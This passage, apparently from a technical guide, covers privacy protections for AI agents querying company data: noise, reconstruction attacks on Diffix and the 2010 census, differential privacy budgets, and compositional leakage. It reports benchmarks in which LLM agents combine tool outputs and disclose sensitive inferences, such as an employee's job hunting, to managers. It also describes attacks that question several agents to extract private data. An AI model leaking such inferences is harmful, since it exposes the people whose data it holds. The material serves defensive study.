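The consequences are worse if the agent acts because a record seems to be missing. If a manager asks it to close the accounts of customers with no open tickets, it may close the account of someone whose only open ticket is with another team. If it searches for a customer and gets "not found", it may create a duplicate record. An experienced employee would probably know that other teams have tickets too, but the agent may have nothing in its context to suggest this.

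Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may mistake a filtered view for a complete one, but that a warning may reveal that protected data exists. PostgreSQL has an option for cases where a partial result would be dangerous, such as a backup that silently leaves out rows. When an administrator turns the "row_security" setting off, the database still withholds the protected rows, but it returns an error if a policy would have removed any from the result.

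A gateway could offer the same choice between a complete answer and an error. But if the agent can vary its searches freely, it could infer from an error that a hidden ticket matches, and so test guesses as it can with row counts. The gateway should therefore limit this option to fixed tasks, or send the error to a person who is allowed to see all the data.

For ordinary searches, the gateway can attach the same notice to every response, such as "This search covers your team's tickets only". The notice reveals the policy but nothing about the hidden tickets, because it appears whether or not the gateway removed any. The agent cannot tell whether a particular answer is incomplete, but it can write "our team has three reports" instead of "only three customers are affected". A notice that the results exclude "tickets about the merger" would reveal the merger, so the wording needs care.

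The gateway can be more specific when it limits the number of results. If the agent asks for 500 tickets and receives 100, the gateway can safely indicate that more are available, provided that it counts only tickets the agent may see. Without that notice, the agent might report that the team has exactly 100 open tickets.

How much to hide also depends on whether the existence of a record is sensitive. The support agent can usually know that another team has a ticket without causing harm, so "forbidden" is more useful than "not found" because the agent can refer the customer to someone with access. For a ticket about an investigation of an employee, "not found" is better. The gateway can log the real reason and give every failed call a random reference number, which the agent can pass on to an administrator who is allowed to look it up.

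## Adding noise and limiting the number of answers

When an exact answer would disclose too much, a gateway can add a small random error, which statisticians call noise, instead of refusing to answer. A manager planning next month's shifts can work with "about 4,200 tickets" as well as with the exact number, and an error of a few tickets may be enough to hide whether a particular customer opened one. However, an agent that is allowed to ask many questions can often remove the noise and recover the information it was meant to hide.

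### How repetition removes noise

In the database of university employees, the questioner uses the tracker to find Dodd's salary by subtracting one total ($75K) from another ($90K). Suppose the gateway adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of $10K to every total. The questioner might then receive $97K and $69K, and calculate Dodd's salary as $28K instead of $15K. The error in the difference has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about $14.1K, almost as large as the salary itself.

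But the questioner can ask again. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, and each has standard deviation σ, the average of *m* answers has an error with standard deviation

σ/√*m*.

| Times the questioner asks for each total | Standard deviation of the error in Dodd's salary |
|---|---|
| 1 | $14,100 |
| 4 | $7,100 |
| 100 | $1,400 |
| 10,000 | $140 |

Halving the error takes four times as many queries, which would discourage a person but not an agent.

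The gateway can store each answer and return it whenever the same question is asked again. Repeating a question exactly then reveals nothing new, but the questioner can reword it, for example by asking for the salaries of "women" and then of "everyone except men". Even a gateway that recognised every rewording would have to deal with different questions that overlap.

### Reconstruction from overlapping counts

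Suppose an agent wants to know which of three tickets have private notes that mention a vulnerability. Write 1 for a ticket that does and 0 for one that does not, and let the true values be 1, 0 and 1. The gateway refuses questions about single tickets, but gives noisy counts for groups:

| Group | Noisy count |
|---|---|
| Tickets 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Tickets 2 and 3 | 1 |
| Tickets 1 and 3 | 3 |
| All three | 2 |

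The third count must be wrong, since two tickets cannot contain three matches. The agent can still look for the values that best fit all four counts. The values 1, 0, 1 differ from the counts by a total of 1, and every other combination differs by at least 3.

With 100 tickets there are too many combinations to try, but linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, finds the best fit quickly if it may also use fractions. Let *a*_*q* be the noisy answer to query *q*, which covers a certain group of records. The attacker chooses a number *x*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each record so as to minimise

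Σ_*q* | *a*_*q* − (sum of *x*ᵢ over the records in group *q*) |

and then rounds each *x*ᵢ to 0 or 1.

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 how much noise it takes to prevent someone from reconstructing a database from its answers. Their result, as summarised in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019), is that if a database has *n* entries and the noise grows more slowly than √*n*, a linear program can recover all but a small fraction of the entries from the noisy counts. A system that answers unlimited counting queries therefore needs noise of at least the order of √*n*. For 10,000 entries, √*n* is 100, and noise of that size hardly affects a count of 5,000 but makes a count of 50 meaningless. The theorem describes how the noise must grow with the database, so it does not give an exact safe amount for a particular database size.

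### Attacks on Diffix

Diffix, a commercial system from the startup Aircloak, sat between an analyst and a database, as a gateway would. It added noise to the answers and withheld counts that covered very few people. Its designers promised unlimited queries with little noise, and Aircloak reported that the French data protection authority had found its anonymisation adequate under European law.

From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 to anyone who could defeat Diffix. Cohen and Nissim attacked a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the client numbers and wanted to learn which loans had status "C". The attack needed counts for random groups of clients, but listing each group's members was impractical because Diffix added more noise for every condition in a query. Instead, they used a single arithmetic condition that multiplied the client number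 by a prime, raised the result to a power and tested one digit, which split the clients almost at random.

They sent 3,500 such queries about the 73 clients whose client numbers were between 2000 and 3000. The noise had a standard deviation of 4, and the linear program recovered the status of all 73 loans correctly. It did the same for groups of 110, 130 and 142 clients. The noise was well below √*n* for every group, since √73 is about 8.5 and √142 is about 12.

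Fewer queries would probably have been enough. In simulations with 100 entries and the same noise, average accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 queries and 99% at 2,050. The method also didn't require knowing the client numbers in advance. In another simulation, it found 11 of the 12 client numbers in use within a range of 100, with no false positives.

A second attack exploited the noise. Diffix used "sticky" noise, which gave the same query the same error every time, so averaging repeated answers did not remove it. Each condition in a query added two random amounts to the answer. One depended on the condition's wording, and the other also depended on which people matched the query. In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) showed that this second amount reveals whether two queries match the same people.

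Suppose Bob is the only 37-year-old in his ZIP code, and an attacker wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks for two counts:

- people in Bob's ZIP code who do not have HIV;
- people in Bob's ZIP code who are not 37 and do not have HIV.

If Bob has HIV, he is in neither group. The two queries then match the same people, and most of the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. If Bob does not have HIV, the first group has one more member, and every amount of noise that depends on the group's membership changes. For an attacker who knows five facts about Bob, the variance of the difference is 2 if Bob has HIV and 12 if he does not. The attacker can therefore learn Bob's status from how much the noise varies, without having to detect the one-person difference between the groups.

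A single pair of queries gives only weak evidence, so the attacker repeats the pair with added conditions that don't change who matches, such as "age is not 15" in a database of adults. Diffix treats each version as a new query and draws new noise. Over several versions, the difference between the paired answers stays almost constant if Bob has HIV and fluctuates if he does not.

Gadotti and colleagues tested this on their own implementation of Diffix's published design, using four datasets, one of them simulated. The attacker knew 6 to 40 attributes of each person and correctly inferred another, secret attribute for 87% to 97% of people, using a median of 304 queries per person. A version designed to use fewer queries needed at most 32. It could target 55% of people and was correct for 92% of them.

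Aircloak had responded to an earlier form of the attack by arguing that real data rarely met the attack's assumptions. Gadotti and colleagues disagreed, and the version with dummy conditions includes a test of whether a person is vulnerable.

### Automated attacks and a simpler Diffix

These attacks took experts a long time to design. Creţu, Cully and Houssiau (2022), in *QuerySnout*, and a fourth colleague automated the work with a program that needs only a copy of the protection software and some data to practise on:

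1. The program creates 100 random sets of 100 queries each.
2. It runs every set on thousands of practice databases in which it knows the target's secret.
3. It trains a simple statistical model to predict the secret from the answers.
4. It keeps the sets that predict best, makes small random changes to copies of them, and repeats the process for up to 200 rounds.

Against Diffix, the program inferred a yes-or-no secret with 78% to 80% accuracy when it had been trained on similar data, compared with 73% to 77% for the best manual attack and 50% for guessing. An attacker who knew everything in the database except the target's secret reached 88% to 92%. Limiting the number of queries helped only modestly. On one dataset, reducing the limit from 100 queries to 10 lowered accuracy from 78% to 69%.

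Aircloak added new restrictions as researchers found new attacks. One restriction refused certain conditions on any field in which at least 80% of the values identify a single person. *QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) introduced a search for attacks that is 18 times as fast as QuerySnout and found ways around the restrictions.

Diffix's designers eventually removed most of the query language. *Diffix Elm* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that counts records by group, such as by age and gender, but does not let the analyst choose conditions. Stevanoski and colleagues note that every known attack of this kind on Diffix relied on such conditions, and that removing them makes the system much less useful for general analysis. Diffix Elm keeps the sticky noise and still allows unlimited queries. It also has a mode with more features for analysts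 the data's owner trusts not to attack it. Francis and colleagues say that earlier versions were never widely used because they were hard to evaluate, install and use.

Diffix Elm's designers based their case for its safety on measuring every attack they knew of. The history of earlier versions suggests that this is weak evidence of safety against attacks nobody has found yet. Limiting an agent to fixed searches also stops it from building the overlapping groups that these attacks need.

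### Rebuilding the 2010 US census

Published tables can have the same weakness even though outsiders don't choose the queries. The US Census Bureau released more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census, many for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. Suppose one table for a block shows two residents, a man aged 30 to 34 and a woman aged 60 or 61. If another table shows that the only white resident is a woman, and a third shows one Asian resident, a reader can reconstruct each person's record of sex, age range and race.

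Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, reconstructed records for the whole country from 34 of the 180 sets of published tables. In 70% of the inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, they reconstructed every resident's sex, age group, race and ethnicity exactly. An attacker could confirm from the published tables alone that these records were right. The Census Bureau had swapped some households between areas before it made the tables, so the reconstruction reproduces the swapped data, which sometimes differ from the original answers.

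Reconstructed records have no names, and the dispute is mainly about how many people an attacker could identify by matching the records with another source. According to *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), the Bureau's worst-case estimate was about 180 million people, or 58% of the population. That estimate assumed the attacker already had the names and addresses in the Bureau's confidential file.

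Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each assigns the identities differently. Ruggles and Van Riper argued in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* that random guessing would produce many of the same matches. Most blocks are fairly uniform, and guessing that everyone has the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right 77.8% of the time.

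The newer figures address much of this. Muralidhar's objection does not apply to the 97 million records that an attacker can verify, though it may still apply to the others. To account for guessing, Abowd and colleagues looked at 3.4 million people who were unique on their block and whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination there. Guessing the most common combination would be wrong for all of them, but the attack inferred their census answers with 95% accuracy. The evidence is therefore stronger for a serious risk to a few million people than for the claim about 180 million.

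The Bureau protected its 2020 census with differential privacy, which adds measured amounts of noise. Abowd, then its chief scientist, and colleagues found that this stopped the reconstruction attack and kept the data accurate enough for drawing voting districts. They found that the alternatives failed at one or the other.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned it from using noise. MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that the Bureau must now either publish coarser statistics or withhold them. A department spokesperson said that indiscriminate noise had undermined confidence in the data. Abowd expects the loss of detail to make the 2030 figures unusable for most people who draw districts. Bureau officials have since conceded that the rule will prevent them from publishing some data, according to Talking Points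 Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

### Differential privacy

Noninterference requires everything an observer sees to stay the same when a secret changes. Differential privacy allows a small change, but limits its size. Let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that differ only in one person's data, and let *M* be a method that produces random answers. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

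Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*].

The condition holds in both directions, so the likelihood ratio between the two databases in Bayes' rule lies between *e*^−ε and *e*^ε. Suppose an observer knows everything in the database except one yes-or-no fact about Bob, and thinks yes and no are equally likely. After seeing the answer, the observer can be at most 52.5% sure of the fact if ε is 0.1, and at most 73% sure if ε is 1.

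The simplest way to meet the condition for a number is the Laplace mechanism. Let Δ be the most that one person's data can change the true answer. The mechanism adds noise *z* with probability density

(ε/2Δ) × *e*^(−ε|*z*|/Δ).

Changing one person's data shifts this curve by at most Δ, so its height at any point changes by a factor of at most *e*^ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × Δ/ε.

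For a count of people, Δ is 1. Creţu and colleagues tested the best possible attack on such a system, in which the attacker asks for a count that includes the target only if the secret has a particular value:

| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | about 70% |
| 5 | 0.28 | about 96% |
| 10 | 0.14 | more than 99% |

A system with ε = 10 satisfies the definition of differential privacy but gives this target almost no protection. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor whether the product is differentially private and what value of ε it uses.

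Totals need more noise than counts. If salaries cannot exceed $30K, one employee can change a total by up to $30K, and with ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about $42K. That much noise makes the women's total of $90K too inaccurate to be useful, but it is only about 0.03% of a $150 million payroll in an organisation of 10,000 people. Differential privacy therefore works well only for large groups, which is unavoidable if the answer must not depend much on any one person.

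The operator also has to decide whether the guarantee covers a single ticket or all of a customer's tickets. A customer who can open 50 tickets can change a ticket count by 50, so noise sized to hide one ticket is too small to hide the customer. To protect the customer, the gateway can count only a few tickets from each one or add more noise. Stevanoski and colleagues note that Google Maps has used the weaker guarantee, which protects single events but not everything a user does.

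Differential privacy does not prevent inference from general patterns. An agent can still learn from noisy counts that the highest-priority tickets often involve a security flaw, and apply this to a ticket it can see. The Laplace mechanism also does not help when an agent opens an individual ticket, because noise large enough to hide the ticket would make the result useless.

### The privacy budget

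Privacy losses add up. If one answer can change the odds by a factor of *e*^ε₁ and another, with independent noise, by a factor of *e*^ε₂, the two together can change them by

*e*^ε₁ × *e*^ε₂ = *e*^(ε₁ + ε₂).

The gateway can therefore set a privacy budget, a limit on the total of the ε values, and subtract each answer's ε from it. The sum is valid even if the questions overlap, so the budget limits reconstruction as well as averaging.

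Suppose the privacy budget is ε = 1 and an agent wants a count. If it spends the whole budget on one question, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If it asks the same question 100 times at ε = 0.01 each, the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of about 141. Averaging the answers reduces this to about 14, which is still ten times the noise from asking once.

The drawback is that the gateway must eventually stop answering. With a budget of 1 for 100 different counts, each count is off by about 141, which may be acceptable for a product with 20,000 tickets but not for one with 200. Diffix's designers avoided a budget for this reason. Refusals from an exhausted budget reveal nothing about the data, because they depend only on the earlier questions and how much of the budget each one used. The time a system takes to answer can still leak information that the mathematics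 does not cover.

### Who shares a budget, and what happens when it runs out

If five agents each have a budget of ε = 1 and pool their answers, the combined limit is ε = 5. One noisy count with ε = 1 lets an attacker infer a yes-or-no secret with about 70% accuracy. If all five agents request the same count and the attacker averages the answers, accuracy rises to about 80%. Separate budgets for each agent therefore have the same weakness as separate query limits.

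The safest arrangement is one budget for the database, shared by everyone who queries it. The guarantee then holds even if all the users cooperate, but one busy agent can use up the budget for everyone.

A budget for each person, shared by all of that person's agents, is more practical if colleagues are unlikely to cooperate in an attack. The company should still add up the budgets, because the sum is the limit if colleagues do cooperate. For 20 employees with a budget of 1 each, that limit is 20, which is practically no guarantee. The company would then do better to give most employees a standard set of reports instead of queries of their own.

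When the budget runs out, an operator can stop answering or start a new budget and accept a weaker guarantee. Stevanoski and colleagues report that Amazon's service for sharing data between companies and LinkedIn's audience statistics reset their budgets every month. For someone whose data stays in the database, twelve monthly budgets of 1 add up to 12 over a year. Using only new tickets each month helps customers who write once, but a customer who writes every month still accumulates losses.

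Reusing answers avoids much of this. Under the post-processing rule, anyone can repeat, round or calculate with a noisy answer the gateway has released without further privacy loss, because none of these operations uses the original data again. A company could publish a noisy table of tickets by product and week, and every agent could work from it as often as it liked. Agents would still need a privacy budget for questions they couldn't answer from the table.

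### Adding noise once to an agent's private values

The post-processing rule also helps when an agent has to send one person's figures to outside services. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) proposes RootGuard, a system in which an agent holds a patient's measurements and sends them to a medical service that calculates a risk score. The service may store the measurements, or an attacker may control it and ask for them repeatedly.

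Earlier tools add fresh noise to each value they send. If an agent sends one blood-sugar reading to two services, they receive two different noisy copies, and the privacy loss doubles. Derived values cause the same problem. Body-mass index depends on height and weight, so sending a noisy index alongside a noisy height and weight gives the service more information about both. For some formulas, a derived value can reveal much more about the original than the nominal ε suggests. With 1/*x*, for *x* between 1 and 100, the effect can be about 100 times as large.

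RootGuard adds noise to each original value once, at the start, and stores the result. If the service requests height again, it gets the same number. If it requests the body-mass index, the agent calculates it from the stored noisy height and weight. Further requests therefore reveal nothing new about the original values.

The guarantee is a variant called metric differential privacy, in which the limit depends on the distance *d* between two possible values:

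Pr[*M*(*x*) is in *S*] ≤ *e*^(ε × *d*(*x*, *x*′)) × Pr[*M*(*x*′) is in *S*].

A service can hardly tell two similar blood-sugar readings apart, but it can more easily tell a normal reading from a very high one. An ε of 0.1 here cannot be compared with an ε of 0.1 in the standard definition.

Anshumaan and colleagues tested eight medical formulas on data from a US health survey. An attacker who knew how the noise worked tried to reconstruct the original values. The table shows the attacker's error at ε = 0.1 as a percentage of the true values, so a higher figure means better privacy.

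| Attacker's target | Noise | 1 query | 16 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value | Fresh each time | 16.5% | 5.9% |
| One value | Added once | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| All values | Fresh each time | 10.2% | 3.2% |
| All values | Added once | 13.2% | 13.2% |

Fresh noise does worse even at one query because the service also receives the values it needs for the final calculation, which gives the attacker a second noisy copy. After 16 queries about one value, the attacker has 17 copies. By the square-root rule, the error should fall by a factor of √(17/2), or about 2.9, between 1 query and 16, and it fell by a factor of 2.8.

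These figures for noise added once assume that the budget is split equally between the values. The full version of RootGuard gives more of the budget, and so less noise, to the values that matter most for the medical score. The attacker's error on the least protected value is then 15.1%, which is slightly worse for privacy than fresh noise after one query but much better after 16.

The full version also makes the scores more accurate. In a test where the service made two extra requests for each value, the average error in the medical scores was 7.8%, compared with 20.3% for fresh noise under the same total budget. Part of this gain arose because RootGuard could use the budget for all the requests on a single noisy copy of each value, so it added less noise than in the reconstruction test. In 21,600 sessions with a real agent running on GPT-5.4 nano, the corresponding errors were 7.6% and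 22.2%.

RootGuard assumes that the software identifies every private value in what the user provides. If it misses one, the agent sends that value without protection. The software also has to know that body-mass index depends on height and weight, so that it can add noise to those two once and calculate the index from the noisy values. Otherwise, it adds noise to the index separately, which gives the service more information about the private values. The tests covered only numbers and single-user sessions.

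A gateway would be a natural place to store the noisy values, since every agent's calls pass through it. If two agents each stored their own noisy value for the same patient, a service that dealt with both could average the two to reduce the noise. New measurements are harder to handle. A patient's weight changes little from week to week, so a service that receives a new noisy weight every week can average them and get close to the real figure.

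## Sensitive conclusions drawn from several tools

Noise and privacy budgets suit numerical answers from a database. An agent also reads calendars, contacts and messages, and can combine what it finds. Compositional leakage is disclosure that results only from combining responses that are each harmless alone. The linkage that exposed Governor Weld's hospital record is one form of it, but an agent can also make such combinations during ordinary work.

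Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, give the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The agent calls four tools:

- The bank statement shows a restaurant charge.
- The calendar shows a matching lunch.
- The contacts list identifies Jason M. as a recruiter at a competitor.
- The search history includes a search for "non-compete validity", about contract clauses that stop people from joining a competitor.

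The agent infers that the employee may be looking for a job at the competitor and includes this in the report that goes to the employee's manager, even though nobody attacked the system or tampered with a tool.

Suppose that 5% of employees are job hunting, that lunch with a competitor's recruiter is 8 times as common among them as among the rest, and that the search is 15 times as common. By Bayes' rule, the lunch alone raises the probability that an employee is job hunting to about 30%, and the search alone raises it to about 44%. If the two are otherwise unrelated, together they raise it to about 86%. Even the evidence about the lunch comes from two tools, because the calendar shows the lunch and the contacts list gives the guest's job.

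### The mosaic theory

US government lawyers have long used a similar argument for secrecy. According to the mosaic theory, the government should be allowed to withhold a harmless-looking fact because an adversary may be able to combine it with other facts to learn something sensitive. David Pozen, then a law student, examined the theory in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. In an interview that year for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, he objected that the argument could extend to "pretty much anything". The argument is also very hard to rebut, because it refers to unknown adversaries who might use the information in unknown ways.

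Pozen's main example was a case in which the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings without considering what each hearing would reveal, and the court accepted this. He knew of only one Freedom of Information case that the government had lost after using the theory. In that case, the court assessed the claim for itself and ordered the release of summary statistics on a type of FBI search warrant.

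In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) notes that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument. The same distinction matters to a company setting up a gateway. Agents do combine facts, but a rule against any response that might be revealing in combination with others would block nearly everything.

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set a narrower test. Officials could classify a compilation of unclassified items if it revealed an association that no single item revealed and that met the usual standard for classification. Under that standard, they had to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause.

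*Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) favors protecting one of the pieces. Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, relied on a "keystone" principle that nobody may divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. For example, if the titles of military research projects together reveal a secret trend, officials should classify some of the titles. Classifying only the complete list would achieve little, because an adversary could collect the titles and compile the list. In the expense example, the search history can be the keystone, because the report does not need it and the case for job hunting is much weaker without it.

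### Three conditions and a benchmark

Qiao and colleagues define this kind of leak by three conditions. Let *I* be the user's instruction and *S* the conclusion:

1. *S* is sensitive.
2. No single tool response, read together with *I*, supports *S*.
3. Some combination of two or more responses, read together with *I*, does support *S*.

Language models judge whether the responses support *S*, so this is an assessment of evidence and not a logical proof.

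The researchers built a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic cases, each starting from a sensitive conclusion. They split the conclusion into two to five fragments, placed each fragment in a tool response that also contained something the task needed, and then wrote a harmless request that required all of those responses. In each case, the model chooses from six tools and writes an answer from their stored responses.

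One task is to check whether an anonymised record matches an identity-verification file. The record contains a coded marker, and the file explains that the marker refers to custody and a court outcome. GPT-5.4 reported that the two matched. Qwen3-32B also completed the check, but it stated what the marker meant as well.

Across six models, the average completion rate was 98.0% and the average leakage rate was 88.6%. Even the best model, GPT-5.4, leaked in 86.4% of cases. Leakage rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tools to 93.4% when it depended on five. The prompt did not mention privacy, so these results show what models do by default.

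Four of the models could also reason in text before answering. With reasoning turned on, leakage in their final answers fell from 89.4% to 81.4%, but the sensitive conclusion appeared in 82.4% of the reasoning traces. In 440 of 4,000 runs it appeared only in the trace. A company that stores traces or shows them to users therefore has to protect them as well.

Qiao and colleagues tried three privacy instructions, including one that told the model to include only what the task requires. They also trained Qwen3-32B, first on examples of safe answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the instruction with the least leakage in each setting.

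| Setting | Defence | Task completed | Conclusion leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, no reasoning | None | 97.8% | 89.4% |
| | Best instruction | 98.7% | 86.7% |
| Four models, with reasoning | None | 97.9% | 81.4% |
| | Best instruction | 94.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, separate 500-case test | None | 98.8% | 78.4% |
| | Best instruction | 97.8% | 74.0% |
| | Training | 97.4% | 64.8% |

Training helped more than instructions and cost little in completed tasks, but the trained model still leaked in nearly two-thirds of the cases.

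These figures don't measure how often such leaks happen in deployment, because the researchers built a sensitive conclusion into every case. Some of the conclusions also matter less than others. In one case, the secret is that a person has "packet addressing signals" in a network trace, which few people would mind disclosing. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) examines 87 privacy violations by agents and finds that the most common kind was sending a sensitive fact to the wrong recipient. In a smaller group of cases, the agent removed the fact but left enough context to infer it. The agent completed its task in 67 of the 87 cases, so a company that monitors only task success would miss most of these violations.

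### Questioning several agents

The person asking the questions may also be the one who combines the answers. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested an attacker who questions several agents, each with its own table of data. For example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has purchase records, and a third has insurance claims. Their combined answers reveal that a man with no diagnosed heart condition has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he may be worried about his heart.

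The study used 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive conclusion and some with a harmless one. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan of what to ask, so the results do not show how easily an attacker would find one. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed, and the second is the share of harmless scenarios in which the questioner got the right answer.

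| What the agents used to decide | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own data only | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Also a list of sensitive combinations | 36% / 76% | 34% / 67% | 76% / 64% |
| Also the earlier questions | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
| Also an estimate of what the questioner knows | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| The list, a shared history and a joint vote | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

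The list of sensitive combinations made little difference by itself. Estimating what the questioner already knew stopped most attacks but also blocked more harmless requests. The joint vote, in which one objection was enough to refuse, stopped most attacks without blocking more harmless requests. Some of this protection comes from the voting rule rather than the shared history. A single agent that voted several times stopped 81% to 97% of attacks, though it answered fewer harmless questions.

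### Why rules for each tool are not enough

Suppose a company would let an agent use any two of the calendar, contacts list and search history for one task, but not all three. It cannot express this with a separate rule for each tool. Each tool is acceptable in some pair, so each rule has to permit its tool, and together the rules permit all three.

Rules about where data may go have the same limit if they apply to one source at a time. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a policy that lists permitted pairs of source and destination. If calendar entries and contact details may each go to the manager, the policy allows both in the same report. Attackers can exploit this gap by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites an attack of this kind that succeeded 71% of the time across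 14 business scenarios.

Limiting how much each response reveals does not solve the problem either. Suppose the secret is a single bit, 0 or 1. One tool tosses a coin, flips the bit if the coin lands heads, and returns the resulting bit. Another returns how the coin landed. Each response is equally likely to take either value whatever the secret is, so it reveals nothing by itself, but the two together reveal the secret. The coded court marker and its explanation work in much the same way.

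The coin also shows what can go wrong with a limit for each agent. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, consider a chain of *N* agents, each of which has its own secret and passes its output to the next. If the secrets are independent and each agent's output reveals at most ε bits about that agent's own secret, they give an upper limit of

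(2^*N* − 1) × ε

bits on what the final output reveals about all the secrets. For five agents, that is 31ε. This is a ceiling and not a forecast. If the agents' other inputs are unrelated, each agent can pass on at most what it received and add ε of its own, so the total cannot exceed *N*ε. If two agents share an input such as the coin toss, however, neither limit holds. The first agent's output reveals nothing about its secret, and the second agent can still recover it.

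### Separating duties between agents

Separation of duties divides a job so that nobody can complete a harmful action alone. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, supports several such divisions. In one, the agent that builds a program cannot run it, and the agent that runs the program cannot change it.

For the expense report, one agent could read the bank statement and the calendar. A second agent would read the contacts list and tell the first only whether a lunch guest was a business contact. The first agent would not learn that the guest was a recruiter, and neither agent would see the search history.

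This works only if the agents cannot pass on what they know in conversation. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested such leaks by giving private data to one agent and having another try to extract it. In a chain of six agents running Llama 3.1 70B, the attacker recovered 21.8% of the private items when it was next to the target and 1.3% when the two were at opposite ends. The average across all positions in the chain was 13.0%, compared with 25.3% when every agent could talk to every other. GPT-4o leaked much less, at most about 5% on average in any arrangement, and the differences between arrangements were less clear.

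Information can also spread without an attacker. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 tasks with two agents and then with larger groups of four to ten. The share of tasks with any unauthorised disclosure stayed between 61% and 63%. But in the larger groups, protected information reached an added agent that had no right to it in 35% to 50% of tasks, even with no attacker present. Leakage also depended heavily on the software connecting the agents. With the same model and tasks, the leakage rate was 43.4% on AutoGen and 0.3% on Google's Agent Development Kit.

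In conversations of up to 20 turns, 188 of 311 first disclosures came between the first and third turns, so leakage did not build up steadily. Turns that asked an agent to confirm something led to disclosure 25.9% of the time, compared with less than 3% for every other type of turn.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also checked whether two agents, neither of which had received a protected value, could work it out by pooling what they had seen. They found no confirmed case in 172,949 pairs. Their tasks came from a general benchmark of leaks by agents, whereas Qiao and colleagues and Patil and colleagues designed their scenarios so that the fragments fitted together. The result suggests that ordinary forwarding is the more common problem, although other tasks might contain more fragments that fit together.

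To separate duties, a company has to know in advance which sources must stay apart, what the agents may tell each other, and who receives their output. If both agents report to the same manager, the manager can combine their outputs.

### Rules on combinations of sources

A gateway that records earlier calls can enforce a rule such as "no search history after the contacts list in the same task". Unlike the agents in Patil and colleagues' study, it handles the calls to every tool and does not rely on a language model to apply the rule. Choosing which combinations to forbid is difficult. Ten sources have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and most are harmless. An agent may also discover new sources while it works, which is one reason *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* calls the general problem unsolved.

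The combination of sources is also only a rough guide to what the data reveal. In most weeks, the same four tools would show lunches with customers and searches for train times, and a rule blocking the combination would disrupt those reports for no benefit.

A company can make the task manageable by starting with a short list of conclusions that would do real harm and finding a keystone for each. At the support desk, for example, a ticket names the assigned engineer, and the staff directory may show that this person works on the security team. Together, these facts suggest that the ticket concerns a security flaw. If the agent opened the ticket first, the gateway could omit the department when the agent looks up the engineer. If the agent looked up the engineer first, the gateway would have to remove the name from the ticket, because the agent would already have read the department.

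Lahjouji and Colaco find that information-flow control, which attaches labels that follow the data, is the only type of control in their survey that covers both leakage from combinations and inference across sessions. Someone must still decide in advance which combinations of labels are too sensitive for which recipients.

### Judging the final output

The company could instead let the agent combine whatever sources it needs, then have a judge check the report before the manager receives it. This avoids having to predict every combination of sources, but the judge has to recognise a sensitive conclusion. In Qiao and colleagues' benchmark, the leakage judge receives the secret conclusion along with the answer. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) similarly defines disclosure by comparing an agent's output with a set of sensitive records. A judge at a real company would have no record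 that the employee is job hunting, because the agent inferred it.

The judge could instead remove anything from the report that the manager does not need in order to approve the expenses. It would then need a description of the recipient and the task's requirements, which is usually easier to write than a list of every possible secret. For a routine task, a fixed form is more reliable than a judge. If the expense report accepts only a date, an amount, a restaurant and a purpose chosen from a list, the agent has no field in which to mention the recruiter.

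A form is less practical for varied work, and any check on the final output misses information that leaves earlier. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite the AgentLeak benchmark, in which checking only the output missed 41.7% of violations. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents that search the web with access to a company's private documents. Someone who monitors the searches can piece together information that no single search reveals, even if the final report contains none of it.

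## What timing, message size and shared caches reveal

Somebody who cannot read a single message an agent sends may still learn from the messages' timing and size. Who can measure what depends on where they are:

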